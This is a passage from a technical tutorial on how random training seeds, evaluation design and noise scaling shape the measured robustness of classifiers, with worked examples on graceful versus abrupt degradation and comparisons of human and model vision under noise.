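All the draws on one model use the same weights, so they share whatever makes that model better or worse than average. A tester who had trained only model C would get an F1 of about 0.55, however many draws they ran. This figure would look precise because the draws differ little, even though the recipe averages 0.64.

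This calculation assumes that each model receives its own noise draws. If all models share the same draws, as they should in a comparison, a hard draw lowers every model's score. Only using more draws reduces the resulting error in the average F1.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used a similar split to plan an experiment on software agents that search a small grid for a ball. The study trained two types of network with 30 seeds each, tested every trained network on 64 maps, and repeated the tests three times. About ten pairs of training runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task was much less reliable, because 76% of its variance came from randomness in the tests. Detecting the same difference with that verdict would take about a hundred seeds. A noise sweep that reports only whether F1 stayed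 above a threshold could have the same problem, since a tiny change in F1 near the threshold reverses the result.

### Equal clean scores, unequal scores on damaged images

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers with identical settings and different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a huge collection of images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the models on clean images and on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between models:

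| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.759 ± 0.001 | 0.862 ± 0.001 |
| Pixelated | 0.197 ± 0.024 | 0.555 ± 0.008 |
| Altered contrast | 0.091 ± 0.008 | 0.462 ± 0.019 |
| Motion blur | 0.100 ± 0.007 | 0.515 ± 0.008 |
| Altered brightness | 0.607 ± 0.003 | 0.723 ± 0.002 |

If the ResNet-50 scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 models would typically differ by about 0.005 on clean images and 0.11 on pixelated ones. Clean accuracy did not predict accuracy on the damaged images, as the 95% intervals for the correlations all included zero. With 50 models, these intervals extend almost 0.3 either side of the estimate, so a weak relationship is still possible. Accuracy on one corruption did not predict accuracy on another either.

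D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different sets of weights solve the training task equally well, so the random seed determines which set training produces. The differences between them appear only on data unlike the training data.

None of the four corruptions in the table is random noise, and ImageNet-C consists of fixed image files, so no noise seed varied. The experiment shows that training seeds can greatly affect results on damaged data, but it does not measure their effect under noise such as white noise in an EEG. In another experiment, closer to a change of sensor, ten models that detect diabetic eye disease differed more in AUC on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the larger differences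 (p = 0.007).

Models that start from a pretrained network also vary with the seed used in pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Their test statistics imply that the pretraining seed caused about 70% of the variance in accuracy on a task that involves matching pronouns to nouns, and about 20% on one that involves comparing sentences. Both estimates are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. All 30 BiT models started from the same pretrained network, so the table may understate how much BiT varies.

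Newer results show the same pattern. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, propose a training method that favours the parts of a network whose output changes least when an image is damaged. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with eight seeds and measured its accuracy in percent:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
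| Clean | 68.5 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 34.2 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 37.6 |

Across random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.14 points on clean images and 1.0 on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. The models with the best and worst ImageNet-C accuracy have the same clean accuracy. The ImageNet-C figure averages over all 15 corruptions, including random noise, so the spread on any one of them may be larger.

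Changing only the random seed moved the ImageNet-C score of Yang and colleagues' method by up to 3.4 points. They describe this variance as minimal, and all eight models beat an ordinary ResNet-18, which scored 32.9%. But the variation is larger than some of the differences they use to choose between versions of their method. In one comparison, the version they chose scored 35.6% and five alternatives scored between 34.9% and 35.5%, so single runs could not have ranked these six versions reliably.

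### Is the variation real?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation between seeds on clean data comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and some pairs of models differed by more than one point. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the best quarter of the models on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

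The reason is that each model gets a slightly different selection of difficult images wrong. Even if all the models would be equally accurate on unlimited data, these errors rarely balance out exactly on a finite test set. If a share εᵢ of the models misclassifies image i, and errors on different images are independent, the variance they cause is (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Subtracting it leaves an estimate of the real variation:

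real variance ≈ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

On CIFAR-10, independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The real differences between models have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

The effect is much larger on the small test sets common in sensor research. For two classes, Jordan derives a standard deviation of about √(error rate / 2n). With an error rate of 10% on 150 windows, this is 1.8 percentage points, so equally good models could easily differ by three or four points. The formula assumes that if 30% of retrained models label a group of cases positive, about 30% of those cases are positive. Noise may break that assumption, but the subtraction above does not depend on it.

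Jordan also checked whether the argument holds when the test data differ from the training data, using 1,000 ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet. The estimated real standard deviations were:

| Test images | Real standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs meant to match the originals | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
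| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 |

Some of the variation between seeds on shifted data is therefore real, though Jordan could not explain why. None of these test sets contains added sensor noise, but the same reasoning applies to the ImageNet-C results. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 0.197, independent errors can cause a standard deviation of at most 0.0018. D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.024 on pixelated images, so almost all of that variation is real. For the eight ResNet-18 models, the observed standard deviation is 1.0 points, and independent errors can account for at most about 0.2.

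The two studies agree about clean data. D'Amour and colleagues found that randomly distributed errors could explain the differences between their models on clean ImageNet but not on ObjectNet.

Developers who retrain a model many times with different random seeds and keep the one with the best score on clean data are mostly selecting for luck. Keeping the one with the best score under noise may select a better model, but they need new recordings and new noise draws to confirm it.

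### Variation in certified robustness

Some of the largest differences between seeds come from a stricter kind of test. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and ten on images of Mars, in which the task is to detect frost. For each of 100 test images per network, a verification program tried to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel could alter the predicted class. Certified robustness is the percentage of images for which it succeeded. For the MNIST networks, the results were:

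| ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

At ε = 0.007, the best and worst networks were 83 points apart in accuracy. Their clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%.

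A certificate covers the worst case, like the proofs for the satellite classifier, whereas a noise sweep measures average performance. Ten networks with very different certified robustness could therefore have nearly identical F1 scores under white noise of the same size. The program also had only five minutes per image, so some of the variation may come from how easy each network is to analyse.

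The sample of 100 images cannot explain the MNIST result, because if errors were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points. The networks also ranked almost identically on the two halves of the test images, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Le and Cao therefore doubt that Jordan's explanation extends to certified robustness.

The evidence from the Mars images is weaker. At five of the six values of ε, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than chance could produce with 100 images. The correlations between halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on new ones, but ten networks are too few to be sure. With that many networks, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

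Le and Cao also list 11 papers that report improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals. These improvements are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. However, many of those papers use training methods designed to make networks robust, while Le and Cao used ordinary training, so the spread between seeds may differ.

### Why the spread is largest where the curve is steep

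In the MNIST results, the spread is largest halfway down the fall and smaller on either side. This is what we would expect if the seed mainly changes where the fall happens. Suppose that all models have degradation curves of the same shape but different half-loss levels, the noise level at which half of the gap between clean score and floor is gone. Near any given noise level,

standard deviation of the score ≈ slope of the curve × standard deviation of the half-loss level

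For example, each model's AUC might fall from 0.90 to 0.50 along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, with most of the loss spread over 6 dB. The slope is steepest at the midpoint, at 0.073 per decibel. If the noise levels at which the models reach half their loss have a standard deviation of 1 dB, their AUCs near the midpoint have a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 6 dB less noise, the slope is only 0.0035 per decibel and the standard deviation of AUC is below 0.004. The standard deviation is just as small with 6 dB more noise, where all the models are close to guessing.

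The same formula gives a rough estimate for MNIST. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, mean certified robustness falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in ε. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift in ε of about 0.001, or one-seventh of the midpoint value of 0.007. This means that networks can score very differently at a single value of ε even if they differ only modestly in how much change they tolerate.

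The approximation overestimates the standard deviation when the curves are very steep. If each AUC curve fell from 0.90 to 0.50 within 1 dB, the approximation would give a standard deviation of 0.44, which is more than the entire drop of 0.40. The actual standard deviation could reach only about 0.20, when half of the models are still at 0.90 and the other half are at 0.50.

A small spread at one noise level does not prove that a training recipe is stable, because the noise at that level may have harmed none of the models or made all of them fail. Reporting the spread of the half-loss levels in decibels also helps, because that spread does not depend on which noise level the tester picks.

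### How averaging hides abrupt failures

An average over seeds can look gradual even if every model fails suddenly. In this invented example, five models each drop from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.50 within less than 2 dB, but at different noise levels:

| SNR | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 dB | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 dB | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
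| 5 dB | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 3 dB | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 1 dB | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| −1 dB | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each of the five models works normally until it suddenly stops working, and the noise level at which this happens depends on the seed. An operator uses only one model, so they would see this sudden failure rather than the slow decline over 10 dB that the mean suggests. The mean falls by 0.08 at every step, and at 3 dB it is 0.66, a score that none of the models has at any noise level in the table.

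At 3 dB, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.22, about half the distance between the clean score and the floor. It can be that large only if some seeds score near the clean score, others score near the floor, and few fall in between.

The median falls from 0.90 at 5 dB to 0.50 at 3 dB, which correctly shows a sudden failure but hides the two models that have already failed at 5 dB. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found a real case of this in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image are identical, using one type of object, and tested them on other types. Their best configuration had median accuracies over five seeds of 97% to 99% on the three new types, but one of the five models did much worse on all three. In another configuration, two of the five did. All the models in a configuration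 started from the same pretrained weights, so the only random difference was the order of the training data. Tartaglini and colleagues mention the split in a footnote and plot every seed in an appendix, without which readers would see only the medians.

A tester can avoid the artefact by measuring the half-loss level and the transition width (the range of noise over which most of the loss happens) on each model's curve, then averaging those measurements. In the example, the half-loss levels have a mean of 4 dB and a standard deviation of 3.2 dB, and every transition is narrower than 2 dB. Averaging over patients or noise draws can flatten a curve in the same way.

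### Reporting results from a few seeds

The simplest way to report results from a small number of seeds is to plot each model's curve as a thin line, with the mean drawn over them. Five or ten lines fit in one plot, and the reader can see whether the models decline together or fail one by one.

An interval for the mean should use Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few values. With n models and a standard deviation of s between them, the 95% interval is

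mean ± t × s/√n

With five models, the t value for a 95% confidence interval is 2.78, so a standard deviation of 0.05 gives an interval of ±0.06. Using the large-sample value of 1.96 or a simple bootstrap over the five models would give ±0.04. Each model should count once, with its score averaged over its noise draws. Treating five models with three draws each as 15 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

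The same standard deviation of 0.05 means different things with different numbers of models:

| Models | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for one new model | Plausible range of the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.12 | ±0.25 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| 5 | ±0.06 | ±0.15 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| 10 | ±0.04 | ±0.12 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| 20 | ±0.02 | ±0.11 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

The interval for one new model is mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n). It is useful to someone who will train the classifier once and use the result, and it stays wide however many models the tester trains. Papers often print "±0.05" without saying whether this is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. For five models with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval is ±0.06.

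All of these intervals assume that scores are roughly normally distributed. They don't work well when models either work or fail, as in the averaging example at 3 dB, where the interval for one new model would run from −0.01 to 1.33. In such cases it is better to report how many models failed at each noise level.

The report should also give the worst model's score and the number of models trained, since the worst of 20 will usually score lower than the worst of five. A few seeds can still miss a common failure. If 20% of training runs produce a model that collapses under noise, five runs have a 33% chance of producing none, and it takes 14 runs to reduce that chance below 5%.

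## Telling graceful degradation from abrupt failure

A model degrades gracefully if its performance falls over a wide range of noise levels, and fails abruptly if its performance falls within a narrow range. The distinction is much older than machine learning, and its best-known example is television.

### The digital cliff

An analogue television picture gets snowier as the signal weakens, but viewers can follow a programme through a good deal of snow. Digital television sends the picture as bits, plus extra bits that let the receiver correct errors. For the picture to look free of errors, the signal must be strong enough relative to noise and interference (ITU, 2014). Below that level, the receiver can no longer correct the errors, and the picture breaks into blocks, freezes or disappears. Engineers call this the cliff effect. When broadcasters switched off their analogue transmitters,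 some viewers at the edge of the coverage area went from a poor picture to none.

Abrupt failure is a side effect of good error correction. Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2019), in *Low density majority codes and the problem of graceful degradation*, study a channel that delivers each bit intact or loses it. Suppose the sender transmits five bits for every bit of data. The simplest code sends each data bit five times. If the channel loses a share ε of the bits, all five copies disappear with probability ε⁵, and the receiver then has to guess, so the error rate is ε⁵/2. A near-ideal code mixes many data bits into each transmitted bit and makes almost no errors until the channel loses about 80% of the transmitted bits, when the remaining 20% are only just enough to carry the data.

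| Share of bits lost | Errors with five copies | Errors with a near-ideal code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | almost none |
| 70% | 8.4% | almost none |
| 85% | 22% | far too many to use |

The repetition code degrades gracefully, but it performs worse than the near-ideal code at every noise level up to the cliff. Roozbehani and Polyanskiy prove that on this channel, linear codes that come close to the best possible performance at one noise level must have a threshold. But their own codes, which use majority votes over small groups of bits, degrade smoothly and still make fewer errors than repetition at every noise level. *Semantic Communications* (2026) lists the code, modulation, decoder and target error rate among the factors that affect where the cliff occurs.

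### Measuring the shape of a curve

Three numbers describe how a classifier's score falls. They use the share of the loss that has already happened, (clean score − score) / (clean score − floor):

- The half-loss level is the noise level at which this share reaches 50%.
- The transition width is the distance between the noise levels at which it reaches 10% and 90%.
- The maximum slope is the largest fall in score per unit of noise.

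Testers should compute them on each model's own curve, because averaging over seeds can make sudden falls look smooth. In this invented example, both models have a floor of 0.50:

| SNR | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 15 dB | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 dB | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 5 dB | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0 dB | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| −5 dB | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| −10 dB | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Each model has 0.45 to lose, so 10% of the loss has happened at a score of 0.905, half at 0.725 and 90% at 0.545. Model A scores 0.95 at 20 dB and 0.90 at 15 dB, and a straight line between those points reaches 0.905 at 15.5 dB. The same method gives the other values:

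| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Half-loss level | 5.3 dB | 2.5 dB |
| Transition width | 22 dB | 4.4 dB |
| Maximum slope | 0.02 per dB | 0.08 per dB |

Model B's width and slope depend more on the grid's spacing than on the model, because nearly all of its loss falls between two neighbouring levels. When the whole loss falls in one gap, straight-line interpolation always gives a width of 80% of that gap. If the tester adds levels at 3 and 2 dB and finds scores of 0.92 and 0.54, the width drops to about 1 dB and the slope rises to 0.38 per dB. The true transition could still be much narrower than 1 dB.

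With a floor of 0.5, Kurosawa's AUC curves reach half-loss at −0.6 dB for the temporal convolutional network, −3.9 dB for the Transformer and −9.6 dB for CEPHALON. Their maximum slopes are at least 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03 per decibel, respectively. The width of CEPHALON's transition is unknown because it continues beyond −10 dB.

### How the axis changes a curve's appearance

The same fall can look gradual on one plot and sudden on another. Suppose that a sweep runs from σ = 1 to σ = 100 µV. Model C goes from 10% to 90% of its loss between 40 and 80 µV, and Model D between 2 and 8 µV. The transition takes up these shares of the horizontal axis:

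| Horizontal axis | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 40% | 6% |
| Noise power | 48% | 0.6% |
| Decibels | 15% | 30% |

Whether a classifier seems to degrade gradually or fail abruptly can depend on the scale used for noise. On a linear scale of noise power, Model D's performance drops sharply at the left edge of the plot, while Model C's declines gradually across half of the plot's width. On a decibel scale, Model C's performance is the one that falls suddenly.

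A ratio removes some of the ambiguity because it does not depend on the range of the plot. The noise at the end of the transition is twice the noise at the start for Model C (6 dB) and four times for Model D (12 dB). Which axis matters still depends on how the noise grows in use. If a drying electrode adds 2 µV of noise every hour, Model C takes 20 hours to pass through its transition and Model D takes three. If the noise doubles every hour, Model C takes one hour and Model D takes two.

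*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) scales distortions that lack a natural unit, such as blur, by how much they lower people's accuracy. This puts different distortions on one scale, which helps when comparing models. The scale cannot show whether people's accuracy declines gradually, because it is built from their scores.

### Why a linear classifier declines gradually

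A linear classifier divides its inputs with a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change its answer. For white noise, that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation s, however many inputs there are. If every case lies at distance m from the boundary, the classifier is right unless the noise pushes the case further than m in the wrong direction:

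P(right) = Φ(m/s)

Accuracy is 98% at s = m/2, 84% at s = m and 69% at s = 2m. It completes 10% of its fall from 100% to 50% at s = 0.61m, where accuracy is 95%, and 90% of the fall at s = 7.96m, where accuracy is 55%. These two values of s differ by a factor of 13, so the transition is 22 dB wide.

Real cases lie at different distances from the decision boundary, which usually spreads the drop in accuracy over an even wider range of noise levels. If half of them are at m/2 and half at 2m, the accuracies at the same three noise levels are 92%, 83% and 72%.

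The accuracy curve is smooth only because it averages many answers, each of which is either right or wrong. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) applied every possible timing change of one small type to 100 spoken commands, for a total of 725,070 changes. The classifier's average accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.5%, yet 13 of the 84 commands it had recognised failed under at least one change, and five commands accounted for 93% of the harmful changes. These changes were systematic rather than random, but a noise sweep can hide the same kind of failure. Average accuracy may decline gradually even though the detector suddenly stops finding one patient's seizures.

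Functions other than weighted sums can be far more fragile. In *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) study classifiers whose input is a string of bits, some of them flipped by noise. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, a majority vote over 101 bits keeps its answer about 94% of the time. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, keeps its answer only 57% of the time. Jonasson and colleagues prove that untrained networks with independent random weights are stable, like the majority vote, if their depth stays fixed as their width grows, but very sensitive to noise if their depth grows too. Training changes the weights, so this result does not directly apply to trained classifiers.

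A classifier can be fragile without failing abruptly. Parity over 101 bits goes from 10% to 90% of its accuracy loss as the flip rate rises from about 0.05% to 1.1%. The flip rate increases more than twentyfold over that range, although the drop looks abrupt when plotted on an axis from 0 to 50%.

### Why nearly all inputs can fail together

Many networks set negative values to zero and then average over the whole window or image. Noise that is positive as often as negative no longer cancels out after the first of these steps, so the average rises with the strength of the noise. In the simplest version of this effect, the output depends on the total noise energy over d samples:

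E = n₁² + n₂² + … + n_d²

For independent Gaussian noise, E has a mean of dσ² and a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). Its relative spread is therefore √(2/d), or only 1.4% for d = 10,000. One of EEGNet's four-second windows contains about that many values (18 channels × 512 samples = 9,216).

Now suppose a classifier labels a window "seizure" whenever E exceeds a limit. Noise at a given σ adds the same amount of energy to nearly every window, so nearly all of them cross the limit at about the same noise level. Increasing the noise power by less than 4% raises the share of windows above the limit from 10% to 90%. The transition width is 0.16 dB, compared with 22 dB for the linear classifier.

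In practice, the windows also differ in power before noise is added. If the limit is an average power of 10,000 µV² and the clean windows average 2,500 µV² with a standard deviation of 500 µV², most windows cross the limit as the noise power rises from about 6,800 to 8,200 µV². That range is still less than 1 dB wide.

Because d counts independent values, the width of the transition depends on the kind of noise. Slow drift with only ten independent values in a window has a relative spread of 45% and a transition width of about 5 dB. The same classifier could therefore fail abruptly under white noise and more gradually under drift.

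Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, found that under strong noise, AlexNet and another early image classifier, GoogLeNet, answered "bottle" to almost every picture, regardless of its content. The networks would behave this way if noise energy drove their output, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### Saturation and preprocessing limits

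Clipping can increase quickly as noise grows. If a recorder cuts off values beyond ±L and the signal itself is small, Gaussian noise clips 0.3% of samples at σ = L/3, 5% at σ = L/2 and 32% at σ = L. An increase in noise of less than 10 dB takes clipping from a harmless level to about a third of samples. Some activation functions in neural networks also flatten out for large inputs, and once noise pushes them to their limits, their output barely depends on the signal.

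Preprocessing rules can create a cliff even in front of a classifier that would decline gradually. One rule in an earlier example rejects an EEG channel if its highest correlation with any other channel is below 0.4. Suppose that two neighbouring channels have a clean correlation of 0.8 and each receives independent noise. Their correlation becomes

0.8 / (1 + noise power / signal power)

which reaches 0.4 at an SNR of 0 dB. With 10,000 independent samples, the estimated correlation has a standard error of only about 0.008, so channels like these would nearly all pass at 0.5 dB and nearly all fail at −0.5 dB. Real EEG samples are not independent and real pairs of channels differ, which would widen the transition. A tester can identify this cause by recording the share of clipped samples and rejected channels at each noise level.

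### Eight networks and one critical noise level

Physicists study a stricter form of sudden change called a phase transition. A magnet, for example, loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. A small magnet loses it over a range of temperatures, and this range narrows as the magnet gets bigger. Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, looked for the same pattern in image classifiers, with noise in place of temperature and accuracy in place of magnetism.

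Seidler and Abel tested EfficientNet, a family of eight networks with 5.3 to 66 million parameters. All eight lost their accuracy at nearly the same noise level, and the paper puts the critical noise at step 1,845.9 of its scale for every size. They then trained much smaller networks of the same type, starting at about 10,000 parameters, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. The transition width shrank with the number of parameters N roughly as N^(−0.27). By this rule, a network with ten times the parameters has a transition about half as wide, and one with a thousand times the parameters has a transition about 6.5 times narrower.

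The steps come from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise. After t steps, the image's share of the total power is

ᾱ = (1 − β₀)(1 − β₁)…(1 − β_t), where β_s = 0.0001 + 0.000004s

and the SNR is 10 log₁₀(ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)) if the pixels have a variance of 1:

| Step | SNR | Remaining image contrast |
|---|---|---|
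| 500 | 1 dB | 76% |
| 1,000 | −9 dB | 35% |
| 1,500 | −20 dB | 10% |
| 1,846 | −30 dB | 3% |
| 2,000 | −36 dB | 2% |

These figures use the standard form of the scheme, which multiplies the image by √ᾱ. The factor appears in the paper as both √ᾱ and ᾱ, and using ᾱ would put the critical step at −61 dB. Scaling pixels to the range 0 to 1 would reduce their variance and lower every SNR in the table by roughly 12 dB.

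Seidler and Abel describe a sharp bend between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The SNR falls by 27 dB over that range, so a transition spanning the whole range would be wider than the linear classifier's. Near the critical step, the SNR falls by 3.3 dB every 100 steps. The published curves therefore look sharp partly because they are plotted against steps rather than SNR.

The narrowing with network size is stronger evidence. If a transition is already narrow and stays in one place, changing the axis multiplies every width by nearly the same factor, so the exponent doesn't change. This doesn't hold for wide transitions, which the smallest networks are likely to have. Another problem is that Seidler and Abel measure width as the distance between fixed accuracies, such as 0.9 and 0.1, and a small network with poor clean accuracy may never reach 0.9. Measuring each network's loss as a share of its own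 gap would be fairer.

The energy argument may explain the narrowing. An average over k independent units has a spread proportional to 1/√k. The number of weights between two layers grows as the square of the number of units, so the width would shrink as N^(−0.25). The agreement with 0.27 may be a coincidence, since EfficientNets also get deeper as they grow.

A single family of networks is weak evidence for a universal critical point. The eight EfficientNets share a design and a training method, and either could determine the noise level at which they fail. Seidler and Abel had hoped to test other families but lacked the computing power. Kurosawa's three standard networks, trained on the same data, fail at clearly different noise levels. The EfficientNet results show that related networks can fail at a similar noise level and that larger ones can fail more abruptly. Demonstrating a phase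 transition would require the same pattern on an SNR axis, with several seeds of each size.

### What decline is unavoidable

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the noise destroys information. The standard for comparison is the best possible classifier at each noise level, which always chooses the most probable class c given the noisy input y. Its accuracy is

A*(σ) = average over y of max_c P(c | y, σ)

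A* is the highest expected accuracy any classifier can achieve. For added Gaussian noise, A* cannot rise with σ, because a classifier given the cleaner input could add the missing noise and do just as well as one given the noisier input.

If each class is a single point at distance m from the boundary, both classes are equally common, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, no classifier can be more accurate than Φ(m/s), so the gradual decline is entirely unavoidable. A better classifier would avoid most of the abrupt drop caused by the noise's added power, because it would account for that power.

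A* is unknown for real data, but the accuracy of any classifier that does well on noisy inputs sets a lower limit on it. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits with a share of the pixels replaced by random ones. At each level of corruption in the test images, the network that did best had been trained at a similar level. A tester can therefore train a separate model at each noise level and compare it with the frozen one. If the retrained model scores 0.85 and the frozen one 0.60, the frozen model's avoidable loss is at least 0.25.

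In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a large network on six unusual image distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on images rebuilt as mosaics, and from 25% to 67% on images covered with stickers. They suspect that the retrained network used cues that people would not, but those cues must have been in the distorted images.

The same reasoning applies to the EfficientNets. An image of 384 × 384 pixels still contains information at −30 dB, although Seidler and Abel write that the SNR at the transition is so small that none is left. The image's total energy is about 130 times the variance of the noise in one pixel. Two unrelated images therefore lie about 16 noise standard deviations apart, and a linear classifier built from the clean versions could tell the noisy ones apart almost without error. Naming the object in an unfamiliar photograph is much harder, but the EfficientNets'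 failure does not prove that it is impossible.

Even the best possible classifier can fail suddenly. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) analyse artificial data built like a tree, in which the class determines large parts, which determine smaller ones, down to the visible details. They calculate exactly how well an ideal method can recover each level from noisy data. In a very deep tree, the chance of recovering the class drops suddenly at one noise level, while the chance of recovering the small details declines smoothly.

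Sclocchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added noise to photographs and used a diffusion model to remove it. With little noise, only details changed. Above a certain noise level, the result usually showed a different kind of object, sometimes with details of the original, such as a leopard's eyes on a wolf. If classification has such a threshold, every network must fail at or before it, so a sudden failure there would not be a defect of the network.

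### People and networks under noise

People offer another lower limit on what is possible. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues showed grey photographs to five people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 categories. They gave the same task to three networks. Adding a moderate amount of uniform noise (a width of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) had these effects on accuracy:

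| | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 75% |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 44% |
| GoogLeNet | 82% | 34% |
| AlexNet | 70% | 19% |

VGG-16 classified clean images more accurately than people did, but noisy images far less accurately. People still recognised three-quarters of the noisy images, so most of VGG-16's lost accuracy was avoidable.

Current vision models cope much better with this kind of noise. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested recent models on questions about drawings and added Gaussian grain with a σ of up to 40. If that is on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the grain was nearly three times as strong as the noise in the table. Claude Opus 5 lost the most accuracy, 6.1 points, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1. The size of a model's loss was not related to its accuracy on clean drawings. Drawings may be easier to read through grain than photographs, and no people took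 the test, so the two experiments are only roughly comparable.

One reason for the improvement is that noisy pictures are common on the web, where large models get their training images. Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are rare online, none of which is ordinary sensor noise. They tested 58 networks, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19 people on them. The best models matched the best people on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, although people still did better on the strongest version of one, which redraws the image as bent vertical lines.

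People still do much better than models on some other tasks. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine scattered local cues into a whole. Two people recognised 67% of 60 images, while GPT-5.5 recognised 18% and the best of three models recognised 30%.

Accuracy at one noise level does not show which classifier degrades more gradually. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people with 18 networks under 12 kinds of distortion. It used each one's pattern of mistakes to calculate how much information that person or network needs to keep the loss from errors below a given limit, and used the bend in that curve as a measure of abruptness. Most families of networks had a sharper bend than people, including CLIP, whose accuracy was about the same as people's. The study could not distinguish vision transformers from people on this measure.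 Networks trained on noisy images had a gentler bend than people and higher accuracy.

This bend is an indirect measure. Networks with a sharper bend lost accuracy more abruptly under added noise, but less abruptly under distortions such as changed contrast. The networks are also older than those in *Geometric Parrots*. Still, the results for noise-trained networks suggest that when networks decline more abruptly than people, it is because of their particular designs and training data, both of which developers can change.

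### When a sudden failure is safer

A model that fails abruptly, like Model B, is a better choice than one that degrades gracefully if the sensor never gets noisy enough to cause the failure.

A system that degrades gracefully can also perform worse in normal conditions than one that fails abruptly. *Thinking in Tokens, Talking in Bits* (2026) sends images over a simulated radio link designed for an SNR of 3 dB. At 1.5 dB, a conventional scheme that protects all bits equally fails completely. A scheme that protects the important parts more loses the background first, and a classifier can still recognise the object. At 3 dB and above, though, equal protection is several points better.

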